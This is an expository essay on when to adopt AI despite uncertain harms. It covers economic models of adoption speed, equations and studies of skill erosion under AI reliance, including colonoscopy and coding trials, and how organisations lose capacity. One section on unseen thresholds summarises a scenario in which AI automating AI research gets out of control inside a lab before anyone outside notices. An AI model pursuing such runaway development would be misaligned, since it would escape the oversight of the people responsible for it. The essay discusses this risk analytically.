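These periods shouldn't be taken as forecasts. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from adopting it early even if it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions. They recommend taxing use of the technology, ideally at a different rate in each sector, because firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too quickly. If that is impractical, a government can keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

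Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to discover it the more they use it. This assumption can reverse the recommendation.

Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, the harm is 4 per period if it is real, and a gain in the second period counts 90 percent as much as the same gain in the first. At a 30 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. It also shows whether the harm is real, so people can stop using AI if it is and gain another 1 if it isn't. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and full adoption gains 0.43 overall.

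This works only because people can stop. If they can't reduce their use once they have started, the same gamble loses money and they should not adopt AI at all. With a slightly smaller chance of harm, 28 percent, the best rate of adoption is about 42 percent, which is enough to learn something without committing everyone. At 20 percent, someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully, but someone who expected to learn from its use should stop at about 69 percent. (These figures come from Gans's payoff equations. Two formulas in the January 2024 draft don't follow from them.)

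Gans compares his assumption with the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which he calls lab learning.

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | They should adopt it sooner | They should slow down if they were going to adopt it, but may have reason to try it if they weren't |
| As time passes | Learning makes no difference at first | They should slow down if they were going to adopt it |

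Gans argues that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For instance, students might lose motivation when AI makes their work hard to assess but later benefit from personal tuition, and only real use would show the overall effect.

This is a good argument for trying AI in some schools or firms, but a weaker one for rapid adoption everywhere if the harm accumulates slowly. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals the truth after one period. But a short trial reveals little about a slow harm, and by the time the evidence is clear, people may be unable to reverse adoption. Gradual loss of skill could be such a harm, depending on how fast it happens and how well people recover.

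*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning, including learning about side effects that appear only with time. It assumes that nobody can scale a technology back once it has grown. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), made a similar assumption about research, because people cannot unlearn how to build bombs.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit, which caps how much a company can expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower as it learns more. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap usually does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Society benefits from that caution too, even if the company knows more than the regulator and gains more from success or suffers less from failure than the rest of society does.

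Such a cap provably gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. It is also the only such policy that the regulator will always want to stick to later. Slower growth also helps if people use the time to develop safeguards.

The regulator still has to decide where to set the cap, which requires estimating the possible harm and how quickly evidence will arrive.

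### Thresholds that nobody can see

Another objection to waiting, unrelated to stocks, is that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, gives this as the reason humanity can't wait and see.

The main worry is that AI systems could become able to automate all AI research. Development might then get out of control inside a laboratory before any accident had alerted the public. The page compares this with the evolution of the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise very similar. An observer could not have told from the brains alone which species would reach the moon.

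A bridge with an unknown weight limit poses the same problem, even though nothing accumulates on it. Each lorry that crosses safely drives off and leaves the bridge as strong as before. But an engineer who waits for evidence that a lorry is too heavy will get it when the bridge collapses, and even a perfect understanding of mass balance would not protect against this.

The threshold argument also undermines the reassurance people can draw from years without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each such year makes the technology look safer. But a hundred safe crossings by light lorries provide little evidence that a bridge will hold a heavier one, and years of safe use of weaker AI systems may provide equally little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

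How much this argument justifies depends on whether dangerous thresholds exist, how likely the next system is to cross one, and whether tests could give a warning first. The page's only estimate is "a decent chance" that development gets out of control. Even a small chance adds up if people take it repeatedly. If ten successive systems each had a 1 percent chance of crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 percent. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, and whether that was acceptable would depend on what people stood to lose.

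In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests a middle course. Good evidence about some dangers may arrive only after systems that pose them exist, and mature risk management could take decades. He therefore wants companies to adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often. Many of these commitments require a company to strengthen its safeguards if tests find a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company that has made such commitments.

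Under such a commitment, people still wait, but for a test result rather than an accident. That helps only if the test detects the ability before the system can do serious harm. Karnofsky also points out that governments can't revise laws as easily as companies can revise their policies, and that taking powers away from a new agency may require a political battle. This is the sunk-cost argument for waiting, applied to legislation. But companies can also easily weaken commitments that are easy to revise.

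### A short test

Anyone who wants to wait should be able to answer four questions:

1. What will happen to the stock during the wait, given both its inflow and its outflow?
2. How much harm would remain if people acted only once the evidence was clear?
3. What evidence are they waiting for, and when is it likely to arrive?
4. How much of the cost of acting now would they waste if the harm turned out not to be real?

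A wrong answer to the first question suggests stock-flow failure and usually makes the answer to the second too low. The last two questions catch other mistakes, such as waiting for evidence that will never come or treating money as sunk when most of it would be useful anyway.

Two officials might both want to wait ten years before cutting emissions. One expects carbon dioxide to stay level because emissions have stopped growing, so he fails the first question. The other expects the concentration to rise by about 20 ppm. In the terms of the worked example, she estimates the residual harm at 15, which is below the break-even value of 23. Her estimate may be much too low, but she would need better evidence about the damage, rather than a lesson about bathtubs, to change her mind.

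## How unaided skill builds up and erodes under AI use

For people who hand their work to AI, unaided skill is a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse. Anyone who wants to wait before acting on AI dependence should first know how that stock will change in the meantime. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide with instruments, but the only way to measure unaided skill is to take the AI away and see how well people do.

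Relying on AI reduces the inflow of skill from practice and increases the outflow from disuse. If an accountant lets AI prepare a tax return, she misses an hour of practice, and the skill she would have used goes unused for longer. With atmospheric carbon, people can reduce the inflow by emitting less but have little control over the outflow, such as how much the oceans absorb.

### The skill equation

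Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, describes these flows with two short equations. Skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full expertise. While a person works without AI, it changes at the rate

ds/dt = λ(1 − s)

and while she relies on AI, it changes at the rate

ds/dt = −λs

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how fast skill adapts. Beginners gain the most from practice because they have the most left to learn. When people stop practicing, experts lose the most because they have more skill to lose.

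Now take a population in which a share x relies on AI. Averaging over everyone gives the mean skill, S:

dS/dt = λ(1 − x − S)

Mean skill, S, behaves like the water level in the tub that drains faster the fuller it is. The inflow is λ(1 − x), where x is the share of people who rely on AI, and the outflow is λS. Mean skill therefore moves towards 1 − x, with a time constant of 1/λ. If 30 percent of people rely on AI, mean skill settles at 0.7.

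In Lambiotte's model, each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) uses the same equation for a single worker who does a share x of her work with AI, so the equation also covers the more common case of handing over only some tasks.

### Half the work goes to AI

Suppose that λ is 0.2 a year, which gives a time constant of five years. Reliance jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then stops growing. Starting from full expertise, mean skill follows

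S(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.2t)

| Years since the jump | Reliance | Skill | Skill lost in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.002 |

Reliance changes only once, at the start, but skill keeps falling for many years. The loss slows as people have less left to forget, and effectively stops when skill reaches 0.5.

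Reliance is more likely to grow gradually. If it rose steadily to 0.5 over five years and then levelled off, skill would be 0.82 at the end of those five years, and almost two thirds of the eventual loss would still be to come.

Skill recovers as slowly as it erodes in this version of the equation. If everyone gave up AI after ten years of use at 0.5, skill would take five years to climb from 0.57 to 0.84 and ten to reach 0.94.

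The rate of 0.2 a year is only an illustration. Lambiotte measures λ relative to how often people reconsider whether to use AI, so his paper gives no value per year. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites research on disuse that implies half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills. With a half-life of three months, λ would be about 2.8 a year and skill would fall to 0.53 within the first year, a faster loss that would be easier to notice.

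The equation also rests on some pessimistic assumptions, including that work with AI provides no practice and that skill can erode to nothing. Frigerio and colleagues add a floor below which skill can't fall. With a floor of 0.4, a reliance of 0.5 would leave mean skill at 0.7. And if a worker forgets half as fast as she learns, handing over half her tasks would leave her with two thirds of her skill rather than half.

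### Why people may not go back

Skill recovers in the equation once people stop relying on AI. Lambiotte mainly wanted to know whether they would stop.

In his model, work without AI is worth as much as the worker's skill, and an expert's unaided work is worth 1. Work with AI is worth the same amount, b, whoever does it. Every so often, each person looks at a randomly chosen peer and decides whether to copy what that peer does. They are more likely to copy a peer who is doing better.

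A population of experts takes up AI only if b is greater than 1. But once everybody relies on AI and has lost their skill, a drop in b to just below 1 doesn't make them return to working alone. Anyone who does return starts with almost no skill and does badly, so the others have little reason to copy her. Her skill grows while she keeps working alone, and the population follows only if her average skill during that time exceeds b. With Lambiotte's standard settings, this happens only if b is below 0.32.

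Between 0.32 and 1, then, both experts and dependent people stay as they are. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history, so removing a cause does not undo its effect.

The point of return depends on how fast people relearn skills. Doubling that speed raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes return easier. The speed of erosion doesn't affect it, because by then everyone has already lost all their unaided skill. Erosion does affect the earlier tip into full reliance. When b is 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips once about 71 percent use AI if skill erodes half as fast as people relearn it, and once 48 percent do if skill erodes twice as fast as they relearn it.

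A temporary advantage can have the same lasting effect. Lambiotte simulated populations of 10,000 people who occasionally, at random, tried the other way of working. He raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it to 0.6. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect in any of 20 simulations. When the boost lasted 16 weeks, 30 percent of the populations stayed with AI after it ended, and when it lasted 17 weeks, all of them did. A shorter boost could have a lasting effect if skill eroded faster.

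Each person in those populations ends up doing work worth 0.6 when they could be doing work worth 1. On the weekly timescale, a person with no skill would need less than five weeks of practice to do better alone than with AI. Someone who looked ahead would probably accept that. The people in Lambiotte's model only compare how well they and their peers are doing now, which makes lock-in more likely than it would be among people who plan. If relearning took years, though, even a planner might stay with AI.

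The outcome also depends on who holds the remaining skill. In one set of simulations, 70 percent of people used AI and mean skill was 0.6. Some populations returned to independent work and others became fully reliant on AI, depending on whether the skilled people were mostly those who still worked alone. A survey of only average skill and average use would not have shown this difference.

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, and he notes that the exact thresholds depend on how people copy each other. Lock-in also weakens if skilled people get more out of AI. In one variant, the range of b in which both outcomes persist narrows from 0.24 to 0.05. The model is a reason to measure how fast people relearn, but its numbers cannot be used to estimate how long a real discount on AI would have to last.

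### Crowding, adaptive delegation and foresight

Frigerio and colleagues had posted a similar model a month earlier, in October 2026. They assume that AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people use AI, because the results grow more alike. This crowding works against lock-in, so lock-in occurs only if skill erosion has the stronger effect. In their main example, adoption stays low until the benefit of AI reaches about 0.93, then jumps. It then stays high until the benefit falls to about 0.33.

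In this model, more varied AI output makes dependence harder to reverse, because it removes a reason to stop using AI. This is awkward for people who design AI systems, since more varied output would be welcome for most purposes. Frigerio and colleagues also found that lock-in weakens when people rarely change their habits. The population can then split into highly skilled people who work without AI and others who depend on it, a split that can't be seen in the average.

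*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, March 2026) models a single learner. If she always delegates the same share of her tasks, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started. If she delegates more whenever AI gets better results than she does, she ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation.

A learner's starting point determines whether she becomes fully dependent on AI or an expert. In Huang and Vishnoi's standard settings, the AI has a skill of 0.5 and disuse weighs twice as heavily as practice. A learner whose own skill is also 0.5 ends up fully dependent if she starts by delegating more than a third of her tasks, and eventually becomes an expert if she starts by delegating less. Better AI lowers this threshold and lengthens the period in which delegating seems worthwhile.

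In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the learner can do better with AI at first but later do worse than if she had never used it. This result assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, while the AI never does. If the AI already did the task better than any human, she would lose her skill, but her results wouldn't suffer, at least while the AI was available. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, not to predict anyone's skill.

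In all these models, people respond to current results. Caosun and Aral instead imagine a decision-maker who knows exactly how much skill AI will cost and adopts it anyway. In the simplest case, the tool helps novices and experts equally, and output is

output = S + αu − γu²

where u is the share of work done with AI, α is the benefit of the tool and γ makes each further use less helpful. With a discount rate δ, full skill equal to 1, and a rate of learning and forgetting κ (the λ of the earlier example), the best choice is

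u = (α − κ/(δ + κ)) / 2γ

Suppose α and γ are both 1, κ is 0.3 a year and δ is 0.1. The decision-maker then does 12.5 percent of the work with AI. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, then declines as skill erodes, dropping below 1 after about seven years and settling at 0.98. The early gains still outweigh the permanent loss because later years count for less at this discount rate.

A worker who foresees that AI use will erode her skill and chooses it anyway resembles the official who understood accumulation and still wanted to wait. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker is worse off over her lifetime than if AI had never arrived. They prove that a worker with full foresight who sets her own usage never falls into it. The trap requires a conflict of interest, as when a manager who expects to stay three years sets usage at 26 percent, while a worker planning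 ten more years would choose 14 percent. The worker's skill then settles at about 0.75 instead of 0.86, but the manager leaves before the loss matters.

If a tool helps less skilled workers much more than their more skilled colleagues, the less skilled may hand over all their work to it and lose what skill they had, while the more skilled barely use it and keep improving. Caosun and Aral expect this mostly in occupations where expertise takes a long time to build.

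### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the AI was available on some days but not on others.

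The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

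Other explanations are harder to exclude. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections that other researchers published. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly either, as one might expect if the doctors had really become less skilled. (A study of this size could easily miss a fall in the rarer growths.)

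*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, describes the study as randomizing which colonoscopies used AI. But the finding depends on comparing patients seen before the AI system was introduced with patients seen afterward, and they weren't randomly assigned to those two groups.

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. The researchers suggested that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If the doctors used AI for half their procedures and detection was proportional to skill, losing a fifth of their skill in three months would require a λ of more than 2 a year, over ten times the rate in the worked example. The half-lives that Frigerio and colleagues cite allow for a rate that high. But attention can fall just as fast, and it can recover within hours.

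Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Phase | 6 experienced endoscopists | 7 inexperienced endoscopists |
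|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After its removal | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted estimate from the Polish study was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). That estimate lies outside the first interval, but the two intervals overlap, so a modest loss would fit both studies.

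The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks, because the AI didn't help the experienced doctors, and people who get no benefit from a tool have probably not come to rely on it. The study also had no group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo took part in both of the studies that disagree, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups of researchers. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study of the same kind of AI, by Okumura and colleagues, likewise called its results reassuring.

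Outside colonoscopy, the evidence about experts is mostly anecdotal. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer felt less sharp after using AI. The researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch without it, but this test was too informal to show how much skill they had lost. Scientific American describes an older case that didn't involve AI, a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

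Surveys add little evidence on whether AI use erodes skill. Heavy users of AI often report weaker critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that comparing people at one moment can't establish a decline. People who find thinking hard may use AI more.

### Skill that people never acquire

A beginner who relies on AI has little skill to lose, but she may never become good at her work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. The skill equation covers both losing a skill and never building it. With λ again at 0.2 a year, we can compare a beginner who does half her work with AI to one who uses no AI.

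| Years | Expert, half the work with AI | Beginner, half the work with AI | Beginner without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The beginner with AI gets better every year, so an employer who tested her annually would see no sign of harm, even though after ten years she would have only half the skill of a colleague who had practised. The employer could detect an expert's loss from her own past results, but would have to compare the beginner with someone else to see the shortfall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related problem with current data, which record how people use the skills they already have far better than whether newcomers are developing any.

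Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested new learning directly by randomly assigning 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant. Everyone could search the web and read instructions. *Scientific American* reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors. Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time, according to *Brainrot*.

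How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Caosun and Aral note that those who delegated the coding learned least, while those who stayed mentally engaged did better, though still worse than the group without AI. The trial was small, and the quiz came straight after the task. The trial shows that the engineers with AI learned less that day, but it doesn't show a loss of existing skill, because they were only just acquiring the skills involved.

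The largest experiments are harder to classify. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot already loaded with the answers for the first 12, then lost it without warning. They solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent among people who had worked alone throughout.

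Much of that gap may be an artefact. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with a chatbot could reach that threshold by copying its answers. The analysis left out about a quarter of the group without AI, compared with 3 percent of the group with it, so the researchers were probably comparing nearly everyone with AI to roughly the better three quarters of those without.

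Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people, whom they screened with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with 71 percent solved against 77. A gap that large would still be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.019). The difference in how many problems people skipped was no longer significant overall.

| Access to AI and how people used it | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped | Change in solve rate since the first test |
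|---|---|---|---|
| No access (277 people) | 77% | 7% | +1 point |
| Asked for answers (189) | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Asked for hints or explanations (82) | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had access but reported not using it (37) | 89% | 7% | +11 points |

Asking for answers may do the harm and asking for hints may do none, but this is uncertain because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. Those who ignored it did better than people who never had it, and an unused chatbot is very unlikely to have taught them fractions. They were probably more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for answers were probably less determined.

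Fifteen minutes is also too short for disuse to have a noticeable effect. At a λ of 0.2 a year, a person would lose about six millionths of their skill. The AI users missed the practice that the others got from solving eleven similar problems by themselves, and they may also have lost patience with problems that no longer came with answers. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues warn against generalizing their results to all tasks, and they suggest only as a possibility that the effects build up over months of daily use.

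Other experiments show that AI doesn't have to cut off practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI improved pupils' results during practice but left them worse than a control group once it was removed. A version that guided them step by step avoided most of the harm. A 2024 study by Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference afterwards. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) lists a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues whose title states that AI tutoring "outperforms in-class active learning". A tutor of that kind adds to the inflow, an effect the skill equation can't represent.

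Results with AI are a poor guide to unaided skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask for AI help. Those who had asked for it later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. They chose whether to ask, so the AI may not have caused the difference. But they were faster with AI than they later were alone, so a manager who saw only the assisted work would have overestimated their unaided speed.

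### Whether lost skill comes back

A wait-and-see policy depends on people recovering lost skill, but researchers have measured recovery far less than loss. The Polish centres kept using AI, so Budzyń and colleagues couldn't see whether detection would have returned to 28 percent without it. Shen and Tamkin tested their engineers straight after the task, and Liu and colleagues tested people within the same session, so neither study tracked later recovery. The Norwegian endoscopists did go back to working without AI, but they had no measurable loss to recover from.

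Longer studies exist, but they address different questions. In a 2025 study by Barcaui, cited by Caosun and Aral, students who learned with ChatGPT remembered less of the material 45 days later than students who learned without it. This suggests that a shortfall can last for weeks if nobody makes it up, but it doesn't show how quickly the students could have caught up. Rani and colleagues (2026) tested people over several weeks and found that their accuracy straight after using AI declined, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that the study had no comparison group without AI.

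*AI as Teammate* describes lost skill as the easiest kind of harm to repair in principle, because the remedy is to restore the practice that AI displaced. That is plausible, and someone who once had a skill may well regain it faster than she first learned it. The skill equation doesn't include this faster relearning, so it may underestimate the speed of recovery.

The Norwegian design could answer this question if researchers applied it to people who really depend on AI. They would test everyone before they start using AI, let them rely on it for a year or more, take it away, and then test them every month. A similar group would work without AI throughout. The monthly results would show the relearning rate, which return depends on in Lambiotte's model.

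How fast skill recovers could change what a sensible hospital does. Suppose its doctors' skill has dropped to 0.57 and it wants them back at 0.9. With a half-life of three months, this would take about six months of work without AI, so the hospital could reasonably wait for detection to fall and then retrain them. With a half-life of about three and a half years (a λ of 0.2 a year), it would take more than seven years, and a doctor who is 60 now would have retired by then.

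## How organisations lose capacity and how long rebuilding takes

When an experienced doctor retires, the hospital loses both her skill and someone who could have taught it. An institution's capacity therefore depends on more than the average skill of its staff.

Suppose two firms each employ ten equally good engineers. At the first, the engineers range in age from 30 to 60, check each other's designs and write down the reasons for their choices. At the second, all ten are 62, work alone and keep no notes. The two firms would score the same on a skills test, but the second will probably lose nearly all its capacity within five years as its engineers retire. It has no younger engineers to take over, and new hires would have no records to study, no routine for catching mistakes and, before long, no experienced colleagues to teach them.

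### A staffing pipeline

Suppose a firm has 100 senior staff. Each year five retire and are replaced by five trainees who have finished eight years of training, so the firm has 40 trainees at any time. In year 0, managers decide that AI can do much of the beginners' work and cut entry hiring from five people a year to an average of 2.5. In year 10, they return it to five. The yearly rates in the table apply from the year shown.

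| Year | New trainees a year | Promotions a year | Trainees | Senior staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 95 |
| 14 | 5 | 2.5 | 30 | 85 |
| 18 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 75 |
| 28 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 75 |

For eight years the firm saves money and has as many senior staff as before. Managers who wait for evidence of harm see the first decline in year 9. Even if they restore hiring in year 10, when the firm has lost only five senior staff, that is just a fifth of the eventual loss. Senior numbers keep falling until year 18 because the firm has already hired the people who will become senior over those eight years, and there are too few of them.

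Restoring the old hiring rate stops the fall but doesn't refill the stock, because five people still leave for every five who arrive. If everyone works for 20 years after promotion, the small cohorts retire between years 28 and 38. Retirements halve during that decade, and the firm gets back to 100 in year 38.

To recover sooner, the firm has to hire more than five trainees a year. Hiring 7.5 a year for ten years from year 10 would bring it back to 100 seniors in year 28. But in year 18 it would have 60 trainees and only 75 seniors to teach them, twice as many trainees per senior as at the start. Those seniors would also be covering for 25 missing colleagues.

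A single firm can avoid some of this by recruiting experienced people from competitors, but that doesn't help when every firm in the industry has made the same cut. The fall to 75 does no harm if AI has taken over a quarter of the senior work by then. But the managers made the cut in year 0, before they could know whether that would happen, and couldn't fully reverse it once they began to find out.

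### Reading the figures on entry-level jobs

Employment figures are slow to show whether AI is already shrinking such pipelines, because the number of young people in a job is a stock. In the example, halving the hiring rate cuts the number of trainees by only about 6 percent in the first year, whereas figures on new hires would show the change immediately.

Neither kind of figure shows why firms are hiring fewer beginners. Remote work is a serious rival explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can do happen on a screen, so people can also do them from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to someone experienced. If the experienced staff have stopped coming in, a firm may find beginners too hard to train and hire fewer of them, even if it never uses AI. Researchers who compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI could then mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

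The two explanations predict different things. If AI is the cause, entry hiring should also fall in on-site jobs that are exposed to AI. If remote work is the cause, entry hiring should fall in remote jobs even where AI is of little use, and the fall should have begun after 2020, when remote work spread, rather than after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Both could be true, which would make their effects hard to separate.

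The firm in the example runs short of senior staff eight years later whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is remote work, the firm could bring its mentors back to the office and leave its use of AI unchanged. Capacity can also decline while hiring holds steady. If a firm still takes on five beginners a year but lets AI do the work they would have learned from, they may miss much of their training.

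### The accountants who lost their software

An accounting firm in Northern Europe, with nearly 1,000 employees, lost the ability to do one of its basic tasks and didn't notice until it needed it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, tell the story under invented names. (This is probably the case that Scientific American described, although the paper gives seven years of software use rather than more than a decade.)

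The task was to track the depreciation of clients' buildings, machines and vehicles. In the firm's country, company accounts and tax returns follow different depreciation rules. The differences between the two sets of figures build up from year to year, and if nobody adjusts for them, the source of a mismatch is hard to trace later.

Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought specialised software. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose a depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest. It also produced reports that looked like the official tax form and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed.

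As a precaution, the firm made one accountant the "key user", who took outside courses and was supposed to teach the others. The software could also display the reasoning behind its figures. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they rarely opened that display. One recalled tuning out during the internal training, and another simply pasted the suggested answers into her replies to the tax office.

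Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two self-reinforcing processes. In the first, individual accountants stopped checking the software because it was reliable, and because they stopped checking it, they forgot how the task worked. Doing it by hand would then have been harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. In the second, managers saw time saved and no errors. They had no obvious reason to insist on training, so they encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside courses but didn't require it.

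Neither group noticed, because everyone judged the work by its results, and the results were right. Before 2008 the tax office often sent back questions about errors and unclear entries, which also tested whether the accountants understood their own figures. Those questions almost stopped once the software arrived, and managers never assessed the skill separately. An accountant with 15 years at the firm told the researchers that there had been no danger, because the software worked.

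In 2015 senior managers replaced the old system with a single one for the whole company. The new system had no function for fixed assets, and the managers hadn't realised how much the accountants depended on the old one. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise with them.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, a step the old software had handled automatically. One accountant said they hadn't known that somebody had to do it. The firm brought in consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the error and produced correct reports. Another accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

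Rebuilding the skills took a lot of work. The accountants studied old client files, read the manual for the software they no longer had, and tried to work out its calculations from exported spreadsheets. They also read tax law and consulted colleagues in other departments. Managers organised workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some repetitive steps again, this time while spreading the know-how across the team.

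The two-year figure is rough. The researchers interviewed 13 people at the firm and three outside it, but they started in November 2016, when the skill had already gone, and had no test results from before or after. Two of the accountants had also joined the department around the time the software arrived, so some of the skill the firm lacked was skill these two had never fully built.

The firm was also lucky that an accountant who had known the task well was still there, the old files were available, and the supplier was willing to help. Without these advantages, recovery would probably have taken longer. On the other hand, the software was unusually reliable, and an AI system that made visible mistakes might keep people more alert.

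### Why output rises first

Organisations can lose capacity in much the same way without automating anything. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) treat an organisation's capability as a stock that grows with time spent on maintenance, training and improvement, and shrinks as machines wear out, designs age and procedures fall out of date. Output is this capability multiplied by the hours spent on production, so a manager can raise output immediately by moving hours from upkeep to production.

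A hypothetical team spends 30 hours a week on production and 10 on upkeep, and produces 30 units. It then moves 5 hours from upkeep to production. Output rises to 35 at first, because the team's capability has not yet changed. The example assumes that half the upkeep can sustain only half the capability in the long run, and that capability adjusts with a time constant of two years. Output therefore falls back to 30 after about eight months, to 28 after a year, and eventually to 17.5.

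When the team restores the 10 hours of upkeep, output first drops from 17.5 to 15 and takes more than four months just to return to 17.5. A manager who judged the change after three months would conclude that it had failed. Repenning and Sterman found that organisations often abandon an improvement programme for this reason, then try another, which fails in the same way. They call this the capability trap.

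Managers also learn the wrong lesson from the early gain. In an example from the article, a manager pressures workers and gets the equivalent of six more hours of work a week from each. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and four come from skipped training and maintenance. The manager can't see where the hours came from, so she overestimates the slack by a factor of three and is likely to apply more pressure next time.

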